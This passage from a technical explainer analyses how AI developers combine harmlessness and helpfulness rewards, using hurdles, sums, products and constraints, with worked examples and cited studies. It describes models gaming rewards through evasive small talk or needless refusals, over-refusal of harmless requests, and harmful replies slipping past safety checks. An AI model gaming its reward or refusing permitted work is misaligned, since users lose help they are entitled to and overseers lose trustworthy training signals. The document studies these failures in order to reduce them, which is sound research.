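The rule ignores helpfulness on tagged prompts, so it doesn't discourage evasion on the prompts where evasion is most likely. If Meta had tagged the question about household cleaners, training would have rewarded only harmlessness, and an evasive reply could have scored highest.

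### How much safety is enough?

A safety hurdle makes sense only if extra points above it bring little extra safety. *Bounded Rationality for LLMs* (2025) tested this with one model's replies to prompts from a safety data set. A reward model gave the replies harmlessness scores between −36 and 0, and GPT-4 judged whether they were harmless. Over 90% of the replies scoring above −12 were judged harmless. *Safety Recovery in Reasoning Models Is Only a Few Early Steering Steps Away* (2026) found a similar pattern with another score. The share of safe replies rose steeply up to the threshold, then levelled off at about 90%. Its researchers warn that pushing the score higher could make replies overly cautious.

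A plateau at 90% also means that about one reply in ten above the threshold is still unsafe, and raising the threshold further won't reduce that share. A developer who needs fewer harmful answers needs a more accurate score.

*Bounded Rationality for LLMs* turns the idea into a method called SITAlign, which steers each token towards helpfulness while aiming to keep expected harmlessness above a threshold. With GPT-4 as the judge, SITAlign's answers matched or beat a baseline's on helpfulness more often than the best competing method's did, by 22.3 percentage points. However, SITAlign applies its threshold to the average over possible continuations, so an individual reply can still fall below it, whereas a hurdle in best-of-N applies to each finished reply.

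### Gated rewards in recent training

Reinforcement learning can also use a hurdle, usually called a gate, which gives a reply the reward for one quality only if the reply meets a condition on another. The clearest example for evasive answers is in the *Qwen3Guard Technical Report* (2025), for which the Qwen developers trained Qwen3-4B separately with two rewards. The first was 1 for a safe reply and 0 for any other. The second was a helpfulness score, capped at −10 if the reply was unsafe and at −5 if it was a refusal.

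| Qwen3-4B without visible reasoning | Safe replies | Refusals | Win rate on general tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 64.7% | 12.9% | 9.5% |
| Safety reward only | 100.0% | 96.6% | 8.5% |
| Helpfulness with limits | 98.1% | 5.3% | 10.7% |

The test set contained 2,000 harmful prompts and 210 harmless ones, so a model could have a high refusal rate without refusing any harmless prompts. But if the 96.6% rate covers the whole set, the model trained only for safety must have refused at least 64% of the harmless prompts.

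The limits on the helpfulness score removed almost all refusals and seem to have reduced safety only slightly. The reduction was larger according to a stricter judge, a much larger Qwen model, which rated 99.7% of replies safe with the safety reward and 86.5% with the reward with limits. The limit for refusals also depends on a classifier that detects refusals. Small talk about the weekend isn't a refusal, so only the helpfulness score would penalize it.

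*AUDITPLAN* compares a gate with a sum more directly (Jampani, Mishra and Ekbal, 2026). The model first writes a hidden plan, in which it labels the prompt as harmless or as one of two kinds of attack and decides whether to answer. It then writes its reply. With a gate, the model earns two extra points if both the plan and the reply are right, and loses half a point if the reply is safe but the plan is wrong. On a harmless prompt, the model can earn the two points only if it labels the prompt correctly and acts accordingly, so it can't earn them by refusing everything.

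Jampani and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-3B with the gate and also with a plain weighted sum of the same component scores. The model refused 2.0% of harmless prompts after training with the gate and 11.0% after training with the sum. Attacks succeeded 11.6% of the time with the gate and 24.0% with the sum, so the gate made the model more helpful without making it less safe.

This evidence is weak on questions that merely sound dangerous, because the harmless prompts were ordinary requests. Jampani and colleagues also report the spread across three training runs for the gated version but not for the weighted sum, and Lee and colleagues' experiments showed how much training runs can differ. When the plan is wrong, the gate scores an unsafe reply above a safe one (0 versus −0.5), so other parts of the reward have to correct the order.

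Gated rewards have also outperformed summed rewards in mathematics. *H²R* (2026) rewarded a model for good reasoning only if it reached a correct result, and the model solved 45.7% of the test problems. It solved 41.3% with a softer gate and 39.1% with a plain sum. These percentages are consistent with a test of 46 problems, in which case the model solved two more problems with the strict gate than with the softer one, and three more than with the sum.

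A hurdle can reduce a reply's reward by degrees instead of rejecting the reply outright. In *Adversarial Reward Auditing for Active Detection and Mitigation of Reward Hacking* (2026), a second model estimates whether a reply is exploiting a flaw in the reward and reduces the reward accordingly. Among the highest-scoring replies, genuine ones kept about 80% of their reward and exploits kept 5% to 7%, although their original scores had barely differed. When the researchers made the reduction too severe, it began to suppress genuine replies.

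Even a crude check for relevance may help. In *Multimodal Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a model trained on safety questions about images learned to refuse too often when the reward checked only the form of its output. Adding a check for keywords from a reference answer removed the main incentive to refuse. For the question about cleaners, such a check might look for "bleach" and "ammonia", which small talk and most canned refusals don't contain.

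### A relevance hurdle for the question about cleaners

In the running example, 30% of the model's replies are harmful, 65% are careful and 5% are evasive, and the harmlessness score always ranks evasive replies highest and harmful ones lowest. Suppose a relevance check removes 90% of the evasive replies and wrongly removes 10% of the others. Out of every 1,000 replies, 860 then pass: 270 harmful, 585 careful and 5 evasive. The evasive share falls from 5% to 0.58%.

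The harmful share rises from 30% to 31.4% because instructions for making the gas are certainly relevant. A relevance hurdle doesn't protect against harm, so the harmlessness score is still needed to choose among the answers that pass.

| Number to choose from | Evasive reply wins, no check | Evasive reply wins, with check | Careful reply wins, with check |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5.0% | 0.6% | 68.0% |
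| 4 | 18.5% | 2.3% | 96.7% |
| 16 | 56.0% | 8.9% | 91.1% |
| 64 | 96.2% | 31.1% | 68.9% |

With the check, the first column counts only replies that passed. The program has to generate about 19 replies on average to get 16 that pass. If it generates exactly 16 and chooses among those that pass, it picks an evasive reply 7.7% of the time.

Even with a check that makes mistakes one time in ten, the best number of answers to choose from rises from three to five, and the share of careful answers at the best number rises from 83% to 97%.

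Wrongly rejecting a relevant reply matters much less than wrongly rejecting a good job applicant. An employer may not find another good applicant, but a language model can write another careful reply in seconds. If the check wrongly removed 30% of relevant replies instead of 10%, the evasive share of winners chosen from 16 surviving replies would rise only from 8.9% to 11.3%, and the program would have to generate about 24 replies instead of 19. If the check missed 1% of evasive replies instead of 10%, the evasive share would fall from 8.9% to 0.9%. A developer should therefore set the relevance bar fairly high and accept some wasted replies, at least on prompts that deserve an answer.

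### Selection finds the check's mistakes

The relevance hurdle delays the problem but doesn't remove it. When 64 replies pass the check, an evasive one wins 31% of the time. When about 141 pass, the rate reaches 56%, the same as with 16 candidates and no check. Any evasive reply that passes still has the highest harmlessness score, so an evasive reply becomes more likely to win as more replies pass.

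Research on mathematics and programming has found a related effect. *Mining or Synthesis?* (2026) gives a formula for how often an answer that passes a check is wrong:

share of wrong answers among those that pass = (share of wrong answers × rate at which they pass) / overall pass rate.

When the model gets most of its answers wrong, few pass, and a larger share of those that pass are wrong. Human experts re-examined answers that had passed and found that the share of wrong ones grew with the number of attempts the model had needed.

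Suppose a model evades a different question 95% of the time and answers it carefully the other 5%. The same relevance check, which works very well on the question about cleaners, would pass 14% of the replies to this one, and 68% of those would be evasive.

*The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling* (2024) shows that mistakes of this kind limit how many attempts are worth making. When a wrong answer was counted as four times as harmful as a right one was useful, the best number of attempts was at most five for all four models tested, even ignoring the computation used. The check's error rate also varies with the model. *Sample, Mix, or Verify?* (2026) confirmed on sets of programming problems that the rate at which a model's wrong programs pass tests is closely related to the model's accuracy. A developer should therefore measure a relevance check's error rate again whenever the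 underlying model changes.

In practice, the results could be worse than in the example, because a check's mistakes aren't random. For example, a check based on text similarity would tend to pass refusals that repeat the user's words. If the model usually evades a prompt this way, the hurdle would hardly change the result.

### A hurdle on relevance or a hurdle on safety?

LaMDA used safety as the hurdle and ranked the replies that passed by quality, the reverse of the relevance hurdle above. To compare the two, suppose a safety check removes 90% of the harmful replies about cleaners and wrongly removes 10% of the others. Of the replies that remain, 4.5% are harmful, 88.6% careful and 6.8% evasive. The result then depends largely on how the helpfulness score ranks them.

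| Rule | Harmful reply wins | Careful reply wins | Evasive reply wins |
|---|---|---|---|
| Relevance hurdle, then most harmless of 16 | 0.0% | 91.1% | 8.9% |
| Relevance hurdle, then most harmless of 5 | 0.3% | 96.8% | 2.9% |
| Safety hurdle, then most helpful of 16, if careful replies score highest | 0.0% | 100.0% | 0.0% |
| Safety hurdle, then most helpful of 16, if harmful replies score highest | 52.5% | 47.5% | 0.0% |
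| Both hurdles, then a random survivor | 4.8% | 94.4% | 0.8% |

In this example, a safety hurdle works perfectly if careful answers get higher helpfulness scores than harmful ones. If harmful answers score higher, selection favors the ones the safety check missed, and more than half of the selected answers are harmful. Keeping that share below 1% would require the check to catch about 99.9% of harmful answers. This scenario is realistic, since Tanwar and Atanasova's helpfulness-only reward models usually scored the harmful answer above the refusal.

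A mistake by the relevance check gives the user a useless answer, which is less serious than the dangerous answer a faulty safety check may let through. On subjects where a harmful answer could kill someone, applying a relevance hurdle and then ranking by harmlessness is safer, provided that the program chooses from only a few survivors. On ordinary prompts, where perhaps 1% of replies are harmful, applying a safety hurdle and then ranking by helpfulness looks better. At that rate, even if harmful replies scored highest for helpfulness, the same safety check would let one win only 1.8% of the time among 16 survivors.

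A developer can also use both hurdles and then select weakly for harmlessness. In the example, choosing at random among replies that pass both hurdles leaves 4.8% of answers harmful, because no later step catches the harmful replies that the safety check missed. Choosing the most harmless of a handful of replies that pass would remove most of those harmful answers.

### When a refusal is the right answer

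A relevance hurdle can be dangerous when the model should refuse a prompt. Suppose a user asks how to fill a neighbour's flat with poisonous gas, and the model refuses 90% of the time and gives instructions 10% of the time. With 16 candidates and no hurdle, selecting the one with the best harmlessness score practically always produces a refusal. But suppose a relevance check treats refusals as irrelevant and removes 90% of them, along with 10% of the instructions. In about 18% of cases, every refusal fails the check and at least one set of instructions passes, so the user gets instructions.

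The relevance check must therefore test whether a reply *addresses* the request, and it should pass a refusal that gives a reason or offers a safe alternative. A separate minimum for safety also prevents a harmful reply from being selected just because it is the only relevant one.

Another solution is to require an answer only when the prompt should be answered. *Mitigating the Safety-utility Trade-off in LLM Alignment via Adaptive Safe Context Learning* (2026) does this in training. The model can earn up to 1.5 points for safety on harmful prompts. On sensitive prompts that it should answer, it can earn up to 0.5 points for safety and another point for complying. *Reasoning as an Adaptive Defense for Safety* (2025) scores replies to harmful prompts on safety, and replies to harmless and ambiguous prompts on whether they complete the task.

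For borderline prompts, both methods do the opposite of Meta's rule for Llama 2, which counted only safety when a prompt sounded risky. But both depend on sorting prompts correctly. If a developer's program mistakes the question about the neighbour for an innocent one about ventilation, the reward or hurdle will favour answering it.

### When no candidate passes

Selecting by summed score always produces a winner, but with a hurdle every candidate might fail. Ben-Yashar, Nitzan and Vos point out that an employer who uses fixed cut-offs might accept all the applicants or none. For the question that the model evades 95% of the time, all 16 candidates would fail the relevance check in about 9% of cases.

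If no reply passes, it is worth generating a few more. But if the program kept going until one passed, that reply would be evasive 68% of the time on that question. A fixed limit on attempts avoids spending a lot of computation to find an evasive reply that passed by mistake.

After that, what the program should do depends on which hurdle the candidates failed. If some are safe but none is relevant enough, it can lower the relevance hurdle or rank the safe ones by a combined score, since a partly useful answer is better than none. If some are relevant but none is safe, lowering the safety hurdle would defeat its purpose, so the program should return a refusal that explains the problem and suggests a safer source of help, such as a poison control centre for a question about fumes.

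A ready-made refusal is simpler, but it brings back canned text. Jampani and colleagues suggest one as an optional safeguard for when the model plans to refuse but partly complies in its reply. That is reasonable for a real attack. But if the model misread an innocent question while planning, the user gets a stock refusal and no sign that the model could have helped.

In training, a gate that no reply passes causes a different problem. Every reply gets a reward of zero, so the training algorithm has no basis for favoring the better ones and the model learns nothing. *What Broke & Why* (2026), a guide to practical problems in reinforcement learning, recommends gating other rewards behind correctness only when a meaningful share of replies already gets some credit for being correct. Otherwise, it advises developers to train on good examples first, give partial credit or begin with easier tasks.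 For the question about cleaners, partial credit might go to a reply that names the products to keep apart but leaves out what to do if someone has already mixed them.

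## Multi-objective rewards: adding, multiplying and constraining

Developers can combine the scores for harmlessness and helpfulness into one graded reward instead of using a gate. A fairly good reply can then earn more than a bad one even when neither would pass a gate. Developers can add the scores, multiply them, or maximise helpfulness while keeping average harm below a limit. Their choice determines how much reward an evasive reply can earn.

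### The same three replies under each form

Let s be a reply's harmlessness and h its helpfulness, both between 0 and 1. Helpfulness includes relevance, so small talk gets zero. A weighted sum, with weight w on harmlessness, is

reward = w × s + h.

A product is

reward = s × h.

A constraint measures harm as 1 − s and sets a limit, d, on its average:

maximise the average of h, while the average of (1 − s) is at most d.

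The training program still needs a reward for each individual reply, so it uses

reward = h − λ × (1 − s).

The number λ, called a Lagrange multiplier, changes during training. The program raises λ when average harm exceeds the limit and lowers it, though never below zero, when average harm is under the limit. Dai, Pan and colleagues used this approach in Safe RLHF (2023), which *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions* cites as an example of treating safety as a cost.

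The table applies each form to three replies to the question about household cleaners.

| Reply | s | h | Sum, w = 1 | Sum, w = 4 | Product | Constraint, λ = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small talk | 1.0 | 0.0 | 1.0 | 4.0 | 0.00 | 0.0 |
| Careful answer | 0.7 | 0.9 | 1.6 | 3.7 | 0.63 | 0.6 |
| Instructions for making the gas | 0.1 | 1.0 | 1.1 | 1.4 | 0.10 | 0.1 |

Small talk again wins under the sum with w = 4, while the careful answer wins in every other column. Small talk can't win under the product because one of its scores is zero, which makes its product zero.

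Multiplying still lets a high score on one objective make up for a low score on the other, as long as neither is zero. A fully helpful reply with a harmlessness of 0.5 gets a reward of 0.5, which is more than the 0.4 for a perfectly harmless reply with a helpfulness of 0.4. The scores also need a true zero, which a reward model trained on comparisons doesn't provide. If a developer added 1 to every score in the table, small talk would get 2 × 1 = 2 instead of 0. Some raw scores are negative, and multiplying two negative scores gives a positive reward. A developer must therefore convert the scores to a scale with a true zero before multiplying them.

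The constraint behaves like a sum with an adjustable weight. For any fixed λ, its reward equals λ × s + h minus a constant, so it ranks replies the same way as a sum with w = λ. In the example, the careful answer wins if λ is between about 0.17 and 3. Suppose the limit on average harm is 0.3 and the model begins by giving instructions for making the gas. Average harm is 0.9, so λ rises. Once λ passes about 0.17, training favours the careful answer, which brings average harm down to exactly 0.3, and λ stops rising.

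The constraint works badly if the limit is too low or too high. If the limit is 0.1, even the careful answer is too harmful on its own, so the most helpful mixture allowed is one careful answer for every two replies of small talk. If the limit is 0.5, the most helpful mixture allowed contains one set of instructions for making the gas for every two careful answers, because the constraint applies only to the average harm.

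### Stated and effective weights

Even when scores are simply added, each score's influence can differ greatly from the weight the developer gave it. The reason is easiest to see in group relative policy optimization (GRPO), a widely used form of reinforcement learning. For each prompt, GRPO samples a group of replies, subtracts the group's average reward from each reply's reward, and divides the difference by the group's standard deviation. The result, called the advantage, determines how strongly training makes each reply more or less likely.

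Ichihara, Jinnai and colleagues (2025), in *MO-GRPO*, prove that the scores with the largest spread dominate the advantage in an unweighted sum. A weight multiplies a score's spread, so if the scores are unrelated, the correlation between one score and the advantage is

weight × standard deviation of the score / standard deviation of the total.

Suppose replies' harmlessness scores have a standard deviation of 3 and their relevance scores a standard deviation of 0.5. If the two scores are added with equal weights, harmlessness has a correlation of 0.99 with the total and relevance only 0.16. Relevance would need six times the weight to have the same influence. Choosing the best of 16 replies by the equal-weight total would raise harmlessness by about 1.75 standard deviations and relevance by 0.29, if the scores follow bell curves.

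If harmlessness and relevance also correlate at −0.5, relevance has a correlation of −0.36 with their sum. Selecting on the sum would then make replies less relevant, even though relevance adds to it. With equal spreads, each quality would have a correlation of 0.5 with the sum, and both would improve.

Spreads also vary between prompts. Replies to a request for a cake recipe hardly differ in harmlessness, so their ranking depends on helpfulness whatever the weights, while replies to the question about cleaners differ a lot. A developer who checks the weights only on ordinary requests could therefore miss the prompts on which harmlessness dominates.

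Ichihara and colleagues saw this problem when they trained models to translate English into easily readable Japanese. They added a score for translation accuracy to a score for readability, which varied more. Training Llama 3.2 3B on the plain sum raised its readability score from 0.67 to 0.90 but lowered its accuracy score from 0.65 to 0.60. In one example, the model avoided difficult Japanese words by writing in English, and its sentence scored 0.99 for readability. A judge preferred the trained model's translations to the original model's only 36% of the time.

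To remedy this, they normalise each score before adding it, by subtracting the group's average for that score and dividing by its standard deviation. With this change, the judge preferred the trained model 69% of the time. In *GDPO*, Liu, Dong and colleagues (2026) independently normalise each score in the same way, then rescale the totals across the whole training batch.

Normalising can also create a problem when one score barely varies. Suppose a group has seven careful replies, each with 0.99 for harmlessness and 1 for helpfulness, and one reply of small talk with 1.00 and 0. The careful replies have the higher plain sum, 1.99 against 1.00. After normalisation, the small talk gets +2.65 for harmlessness and −2.65 for helpfulness, while each careful reply gets −0.38 and +0.38. All eight totals are zero, so a 0.01 advantage in harmlessness has cancelled the failure to answer. *Question-Specific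 Knowledge Graphs for Efficient Visual Reasoning* (2026) adds a small constant to each standard deviation to guard against scores with almost no spread, but this helps only if the constant is large enough compared with the spread.

Normalising the scores doesn't stop a model from trading one for another, either. *BalCapRL* (2026), which trains models to caption images, proves that a plain weighted sum gives the same training signal to all combinations of scores with the same total, while normalising each score first generally gives them different signals. But within one group of replies, normalising amounts to dividing each weight by that score's spread. The result is still a weighted sum, so high harmlessness can still make up for irrelevance, though at a different rate.

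The difficulty of each objective also matters. Liu and colleagues trained DeepSeek-R1-7B on mathematics with one reward for a correct answer and another for using no more than 4,000 tokens. Keeping to the length limit was much easier than being correct. Reducing the weight on length from 1 to 0.5 barely changed how often answers exceeded the limit, and only a weight of 0.25 had a clear effect. Giving the length reward only when the answer was correct worked better. With normalised scores, this raised accuracy on competition problems from 53.1% to 57.7%, but it also raised the share of overlong answers from 0.2% to 12.3%.

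Similarly, refusing is easier than writing a careful answer to a sensitive question. Modestly reducing the weight on harmlessness may therefore change little, since a model can learn to refuse long before it learns to answer safely.

### Combining the objectives in the data

Developers can also combine objectives before any reply gets a reward, by training one reward model on both kinds of comparison. Bai and colleagues varied the relative importance of the two kinds through the loss:

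total loss = helpfulness loss + k × harmlessness loss.

Raising k from 1 to 10 reduced accuracy on helpfulness comparisons by 7.4% for a reward model with 13 million parameters, but by only 1.5% for one with 52 billion. Larger models were also much less sensitive to the proportions of the two kinds of data. A large model can presumably learn when each standard applies, while a small one tends to apply the same standard everywhere.

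The small loss in the largest model is encouraging, but these comparisons used ordinary requests for help. As with Llama 2, they could miss a growing preference for refusals when a question sounds dangerous.

Bai and colleagues' other adjustment was to use a larger share of helpfulness prompts in reinforcement learning. This leaves every score unchanged, so if the reward model ranked a refusal above a careful answer to the question about cleaners, it still will. The extra prompts can help only indirectly, by teaching the language model to answer other questions and by reducing the share of training on prompts where refusals score highest.

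### Sums with a penalty for refusing

A more direct approach is to include a penalty for over-refusal in the sum. Cai, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *When Reasoning Is Not Enough*, did this in SAFE-PRO, a training method for models that read images as well as text. Their reward is

reward = safety + 0.2 × helpfulness − 0.3 × over-refusal + 0.05 × efficiency.

Over-refusal is 1 if the model refuses a harmless request and 0 otherwise. Efficiency is higher when the model asks the user fewer clarifying questions.

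A refusal and a safe answer to a harmless request both earn the full point for safety, so the penalty of 0.3, though smaller, has a large effect on which scores higher. When Cai and colleagues removed it, refusals on MOSSBench, a collection of harmless requests that look dangerous, rose from 19.7% to 33.5%. Successful attacks on a separate set of conversations also rose slightly, from 15.8% to 18.0%, so the penalty apparently didn't make the model less safe.

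In early experiments with roughly equal weights on safety and over-refusal, the model swung between refusing too much and complying with unsafe requests. Cai and colleagues mention this in one sentence and give no figures. A simple calculation suggests a possible cause. Suppose the model thinks a request is harmless with probability b, and that answering a harmful request earns nothing. Leaving out helpfulness and efficiency, answering earns b on average and refusing earns

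1 − (weight on over-refusal) × b.

With a weight of 1, refusing is better when b is below 50%. A model that can't tell harmless requests from harmful ones would be close to 50%, so a small change in its estimate would reverse the best choice. With a weight of 0.3, refusing is better whenever b is below 77%.

SAFE-PRO also trains the model to ask when it isn't sure what the user intends. In one example, a picture shows a bleach disinfectant and an acidic toilet cleaner, and the user asks the model to follow the instructions on the labels. A model without SAFE-PRO training worked out the quantities and told the user to combine the liquids, which would release chlorine gas. The SAFE-PRO model asked whether the user meant to use one product or mix them, and warned that mixing could be extremely dangerous.

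After SAFE-PRO training, Qwen2.5-VL-7B refused 19.7% of MOSSBench's harmless requests, down from 24.6%. Its accuracy on a test that mixes safe and unsafe situations rose from 55.4% to 79.6%. The questions seem essential to the lower refusal rate, since a version trained without them refused 35.2% of the harmless requests.

*Multimodal Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning* compares a reward that includes the keyword check from the previous section with one that ignores an answer's content. The researchers designed the second reward to depend only on the type of request and whether the reply contained a refusal phrase, apart from small adjustments for length and repetition. The keyword reward used different point values, halved them, and then added as many as three points for words shared with a reference answer.

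| Type of request | Content ignored: refusal | Content ignored: answer | Content checked: refusal | Content checked: answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Risky | +3.0 | −3.0 | +2.0 | −2.5 |
| Harmless | −1.5 | +1.5 | −1.5 | +1.0 |
| Ambiguous | +2.0 | +0.5 | −0.2 | +0.5 |

(The last two columns give the points before halving.)

With the content-blind reward, refusing an ambiguous request earned four times as much as answering it. After the smallest model was trained with this reward on data that included ambiguous requests, a judge classified 48.1% of its replies as exploiting the reward, a category that covers needless refusals and generic or irrelevant answers. With the reward that checked content, the share was 30.6%.

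The check on content probably explains more of this difference than the +2.0 for refusing ambiguous requests. When the researchers left ambiguous requests out of the data, the shares were 42.6% and 25.5%, a gap of almost the same size. Adding ambiguous requests increased the failures by about five percentage points under both rewards.

The content-blind reward encourages over-refusal even without them. If a model is unsure whether a request is risky, refusing earns more reward on average than answering whenever the chance of risk is above one third.

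### Separate rewards for reasoning and answer

*Addressing Over-Refusal in LLMs with Competing Rewards* combines separate rewards for a model's written reasoning and its final answer. On harmful prompts, its 1.5-billion-parameter model, SEAR, earned one reward for harmful ideas in its reasoning, up to a cap, and another for a safe final answer. On harmless prompts, it earned a reward for helpfulness. The researchers expected a model that had explored the dangerous reading of a request to be better at judging whether a safe answer was possible.

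When the researchers applied the sum of the two rewards to the whole output, the answers soon became almost perfectly safe. Their safety scores then hardly varied, so most of the differences in the total reward came from the reasoning. The reasoning grew more and more harmful, even on harmless prompts, and the answers to those prompts became less helpful. Applying each reward only to its own part of the output prevented this.

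SEAR scored 0.930 out of 1 on a combined measure of safety and compliance with harmless requests, compared with 0.910 for the summed reward and 0.892 for a reward based only on the safety of the answer. The measure is a quadratic mean, the square root of the average of the two squared scores, which favours uneven results. A model that resisted every attack and answered half of the harmless prompts would score 0.79, while one with 75% on both would score 0.75. Even a model that refused everything would score 0.71. SEAR's higher score is therefore weak evidence that it balances safety and compliance better.

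### Multiplying in OpenAI's safe-completion training

OpenAI adopted a product for the safe-completion training that it introduced with GPT-5 in August 2025. As *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions* describes, one reward model scores how well a reply follows the safety policy and another scores its helpfulness. Both scores run from 0 to 1, and the reward is

reward = helpfulness × safety.

A response with a serious violation scores zero for safety, and one with a minor or borderline violation gets an intermediate score. A response earns helpfulness credit for doing what the user asked or for serving the user's interests indirectly, for example by explaining a refusal and offering a relevant alternative.

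The indirect credit is essential when a request can't be fulfilled safely. If a user asks how to gas a neighbour, full instructions get zero for safety. If helpfulness measured only whether the model did what the user asked, a refusal would get zero for helpfulness, and the two replies would tie. With indirect credit, a refusal that gives a reason and offers a relevant alternative can get a high reward, while a flat refusal gets little and small talk almost nothing.

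OpenAI illustrates the change with two requests for the same information about the electrical circuit needed to ignite a firework composition from a distance. One sounds more suspicious than the other. OpenAI's o3, trained to either answer or refuse, answered the innocent-sounding version in full and flatly refused the other. GPT-5 responded to the innocent-sounding version by withholding the specifications and pointing the user to safety standards, the manufacturer's data and licensed professionals.

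On about 9,000 safety-related prompts from ChatGPT users, GPT-5's reasoning version gave safe replies more often than o3, by 9 percentage points when the user's intent was unclear and by 10 when it was malicious. Its safe replies were also more helpful. Flat refusals and off-topic replies both received the lowest helpfulness score, so replacing refusals with off-topic replies can't explain the improvement.

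GPT-5 and o3 differ in many ways besides their safety training, so OpenAI also trained two versions of a smaller model that were meant to differ only in their safety training. Outside reviewers compared the two models in each pair on 2,000 prompts.

| Pair | Safe replies, refusal training | Safe replies, safe completions | Judged more helpful, refusal training | Judged more helpful, safe completions |
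|---|---|---|---|---|
| Controlled pair | 87% | 90% | 30% | 53% |
| o3 and GPT-5 | 85% | 90% | 32% | 56% |

The remaining unsafe replies also tended to be less harmful. On 620 prompts related to biological risks, 42.7% of o3's unsafe replies could cause moderate or serious harm, compared with 14.7% of GPT-5's. A graded safety score encourages this because worse violations reduce the reward more.

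The controlled pair is good evidence for safe-completion training as a whole, but not for multiplication alone. OpenAI also changed the example answers the model learned from before reinforcement learning, and it didn't test adding the same two scores. Rewarding constructive refusals might account for much of the benefit.

Multiplying the scores also depends on the safety score being reasonable. Suppose the reward model is too strict and gives the careful answer about cleaners 0.2 for safety. Even with a helpfulness of 0.9, the answer's reward is 0.18. A polite refusal with a safety of 1 and a helpfulness of 0.3 would get a higher reward, 0.3.

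### When safety and helpfulness stay on one line

Plaut (2026), in *Safety Training May Persist Through Helpfulness Optimization in LLM Agents*, found that training agents for safety and helpfulness together did not avoid the trade-off between the two. Agents are models that carry out tasks with tools, and Plaut tested them on 144 simulated tasks with hidden risks. In one, a user asks the agent to increase a patient's medication but doesn't give the new dose. Judges scored each attempt from 0 to 3 for safety and, separately, for helpfulness.

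Plaut trained four open models with direct preference optimization, which uses pairs of better and worse outputs without a separate reward model. Some models learned from pairs chosen for safety, some from pairs chosen for helpfulness, some from one kind and then the other, and some from pairs chosen by the average of the two scores. The changes in safety and helpfulness from the original models fell close to a single downward line when plotted against each other (R² = 0.77). Training on the average only produced another point on that line.

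The order of training mattered too. Safety training erased almost all of the gain from earlier helpfulness training, whereas 84% of the safety gain remained when helpfulness training came second. Developers may therefore find it hard to correct an overly cautious agent with later helpfulness training.

Plaut suggests that the line could reflect a limit of the training method, too little data, or a real conflict between the two qualities. The typical scores for different behaviours point to a problem with the data.

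| Behaviour | Safety | Helpfulness | Average | Product |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Refuses the whole task | 3 | 0 | 1.5 | 0 |
| Completes the task unsafely | 0–1 | 3 | 1.5–2 | 0–3 |
| Points out missing information and offers options | 3 | 2 | 2.5 | 6 |
| Gathers information, then acts safely | 3 | 3 | 3 | 9 |

Plaut kept a pair only if its two outputs differed by at least 2 points on the relevant score. The highest possible average is 3, so the worse output in a combined pair could average at most 1. A typical refusal averages 1.5 and a typical unsafe completion at least 1.5, so the combined data would almost never have included a pair in which either one ranked below the best behaviour. Plaut notes that far fewer pairs met the requirement for the average than for either score alone, and that this may explain the disappointing result.

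Better data or multiplying the rewards could fix this. With a minimum gap of 6 out of 9, the same share of the scale, training could include pairs in which a refusal loses to a response that gathers information or offers options. Nobody seems to have tested this on these tasks.

Other results in the study also suggest that safety and helpfulness don't have to conflict. In the training outputs that Plaut collected from 27 models, the two were almost unrelated (R² = 0.01). According to one judge, GPT-4.1 and GPT-5.1 both averaged 2.60 for helpfulness, but GPT-5.1 scored 2.51 for safety and GPT-4.1 only 1.77. The two models differ in too many ways to attribute this gap to any one reward, but the comparison shows that an agent can be much safer without being less helpful. SAFE-PRO improved both safety and helpfulness by teaching a model to ask questions, and SafeTune found settings that reduced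 harm and raised relevance.

Some of the conflict is real, since the question about the neighbour has no answer that is both safe and informative. The question about cleaners does have such answers, but the model will learn to give them only if it produces them during training and the reward ranks them above refusals.

The table compares the three forms with the hurdle from the previous section.

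| Form | Effect on an evasive reply | Cost | Typical failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sum | It can win if harmlessness has a large weight or a large spread | Developers must measure spreads and adjust the weights | The model refuses too much, or complies with unsafe requests when the weights favour helpfulness |
| Product | It earns little or nothing, provided the helpfulness score recognises evasion | Both scores need a meaningful zero and reliable values in between | An overly strict safety score puts polite refusals above careful answers |
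| Constraint | It loses under a reasonable limit but can win under a very strict one | Training needs a separate measure of harm and a multiplier that adjusts steadily | A few very harmful replies can fit within an acceptable average |
| Hurdle | The relevance check removes it, whatever its harmlessness score | The program must generate extra replies, and developers must choose a threshold | Evasive replies that pass by mistake win more often as selection gets stronger |
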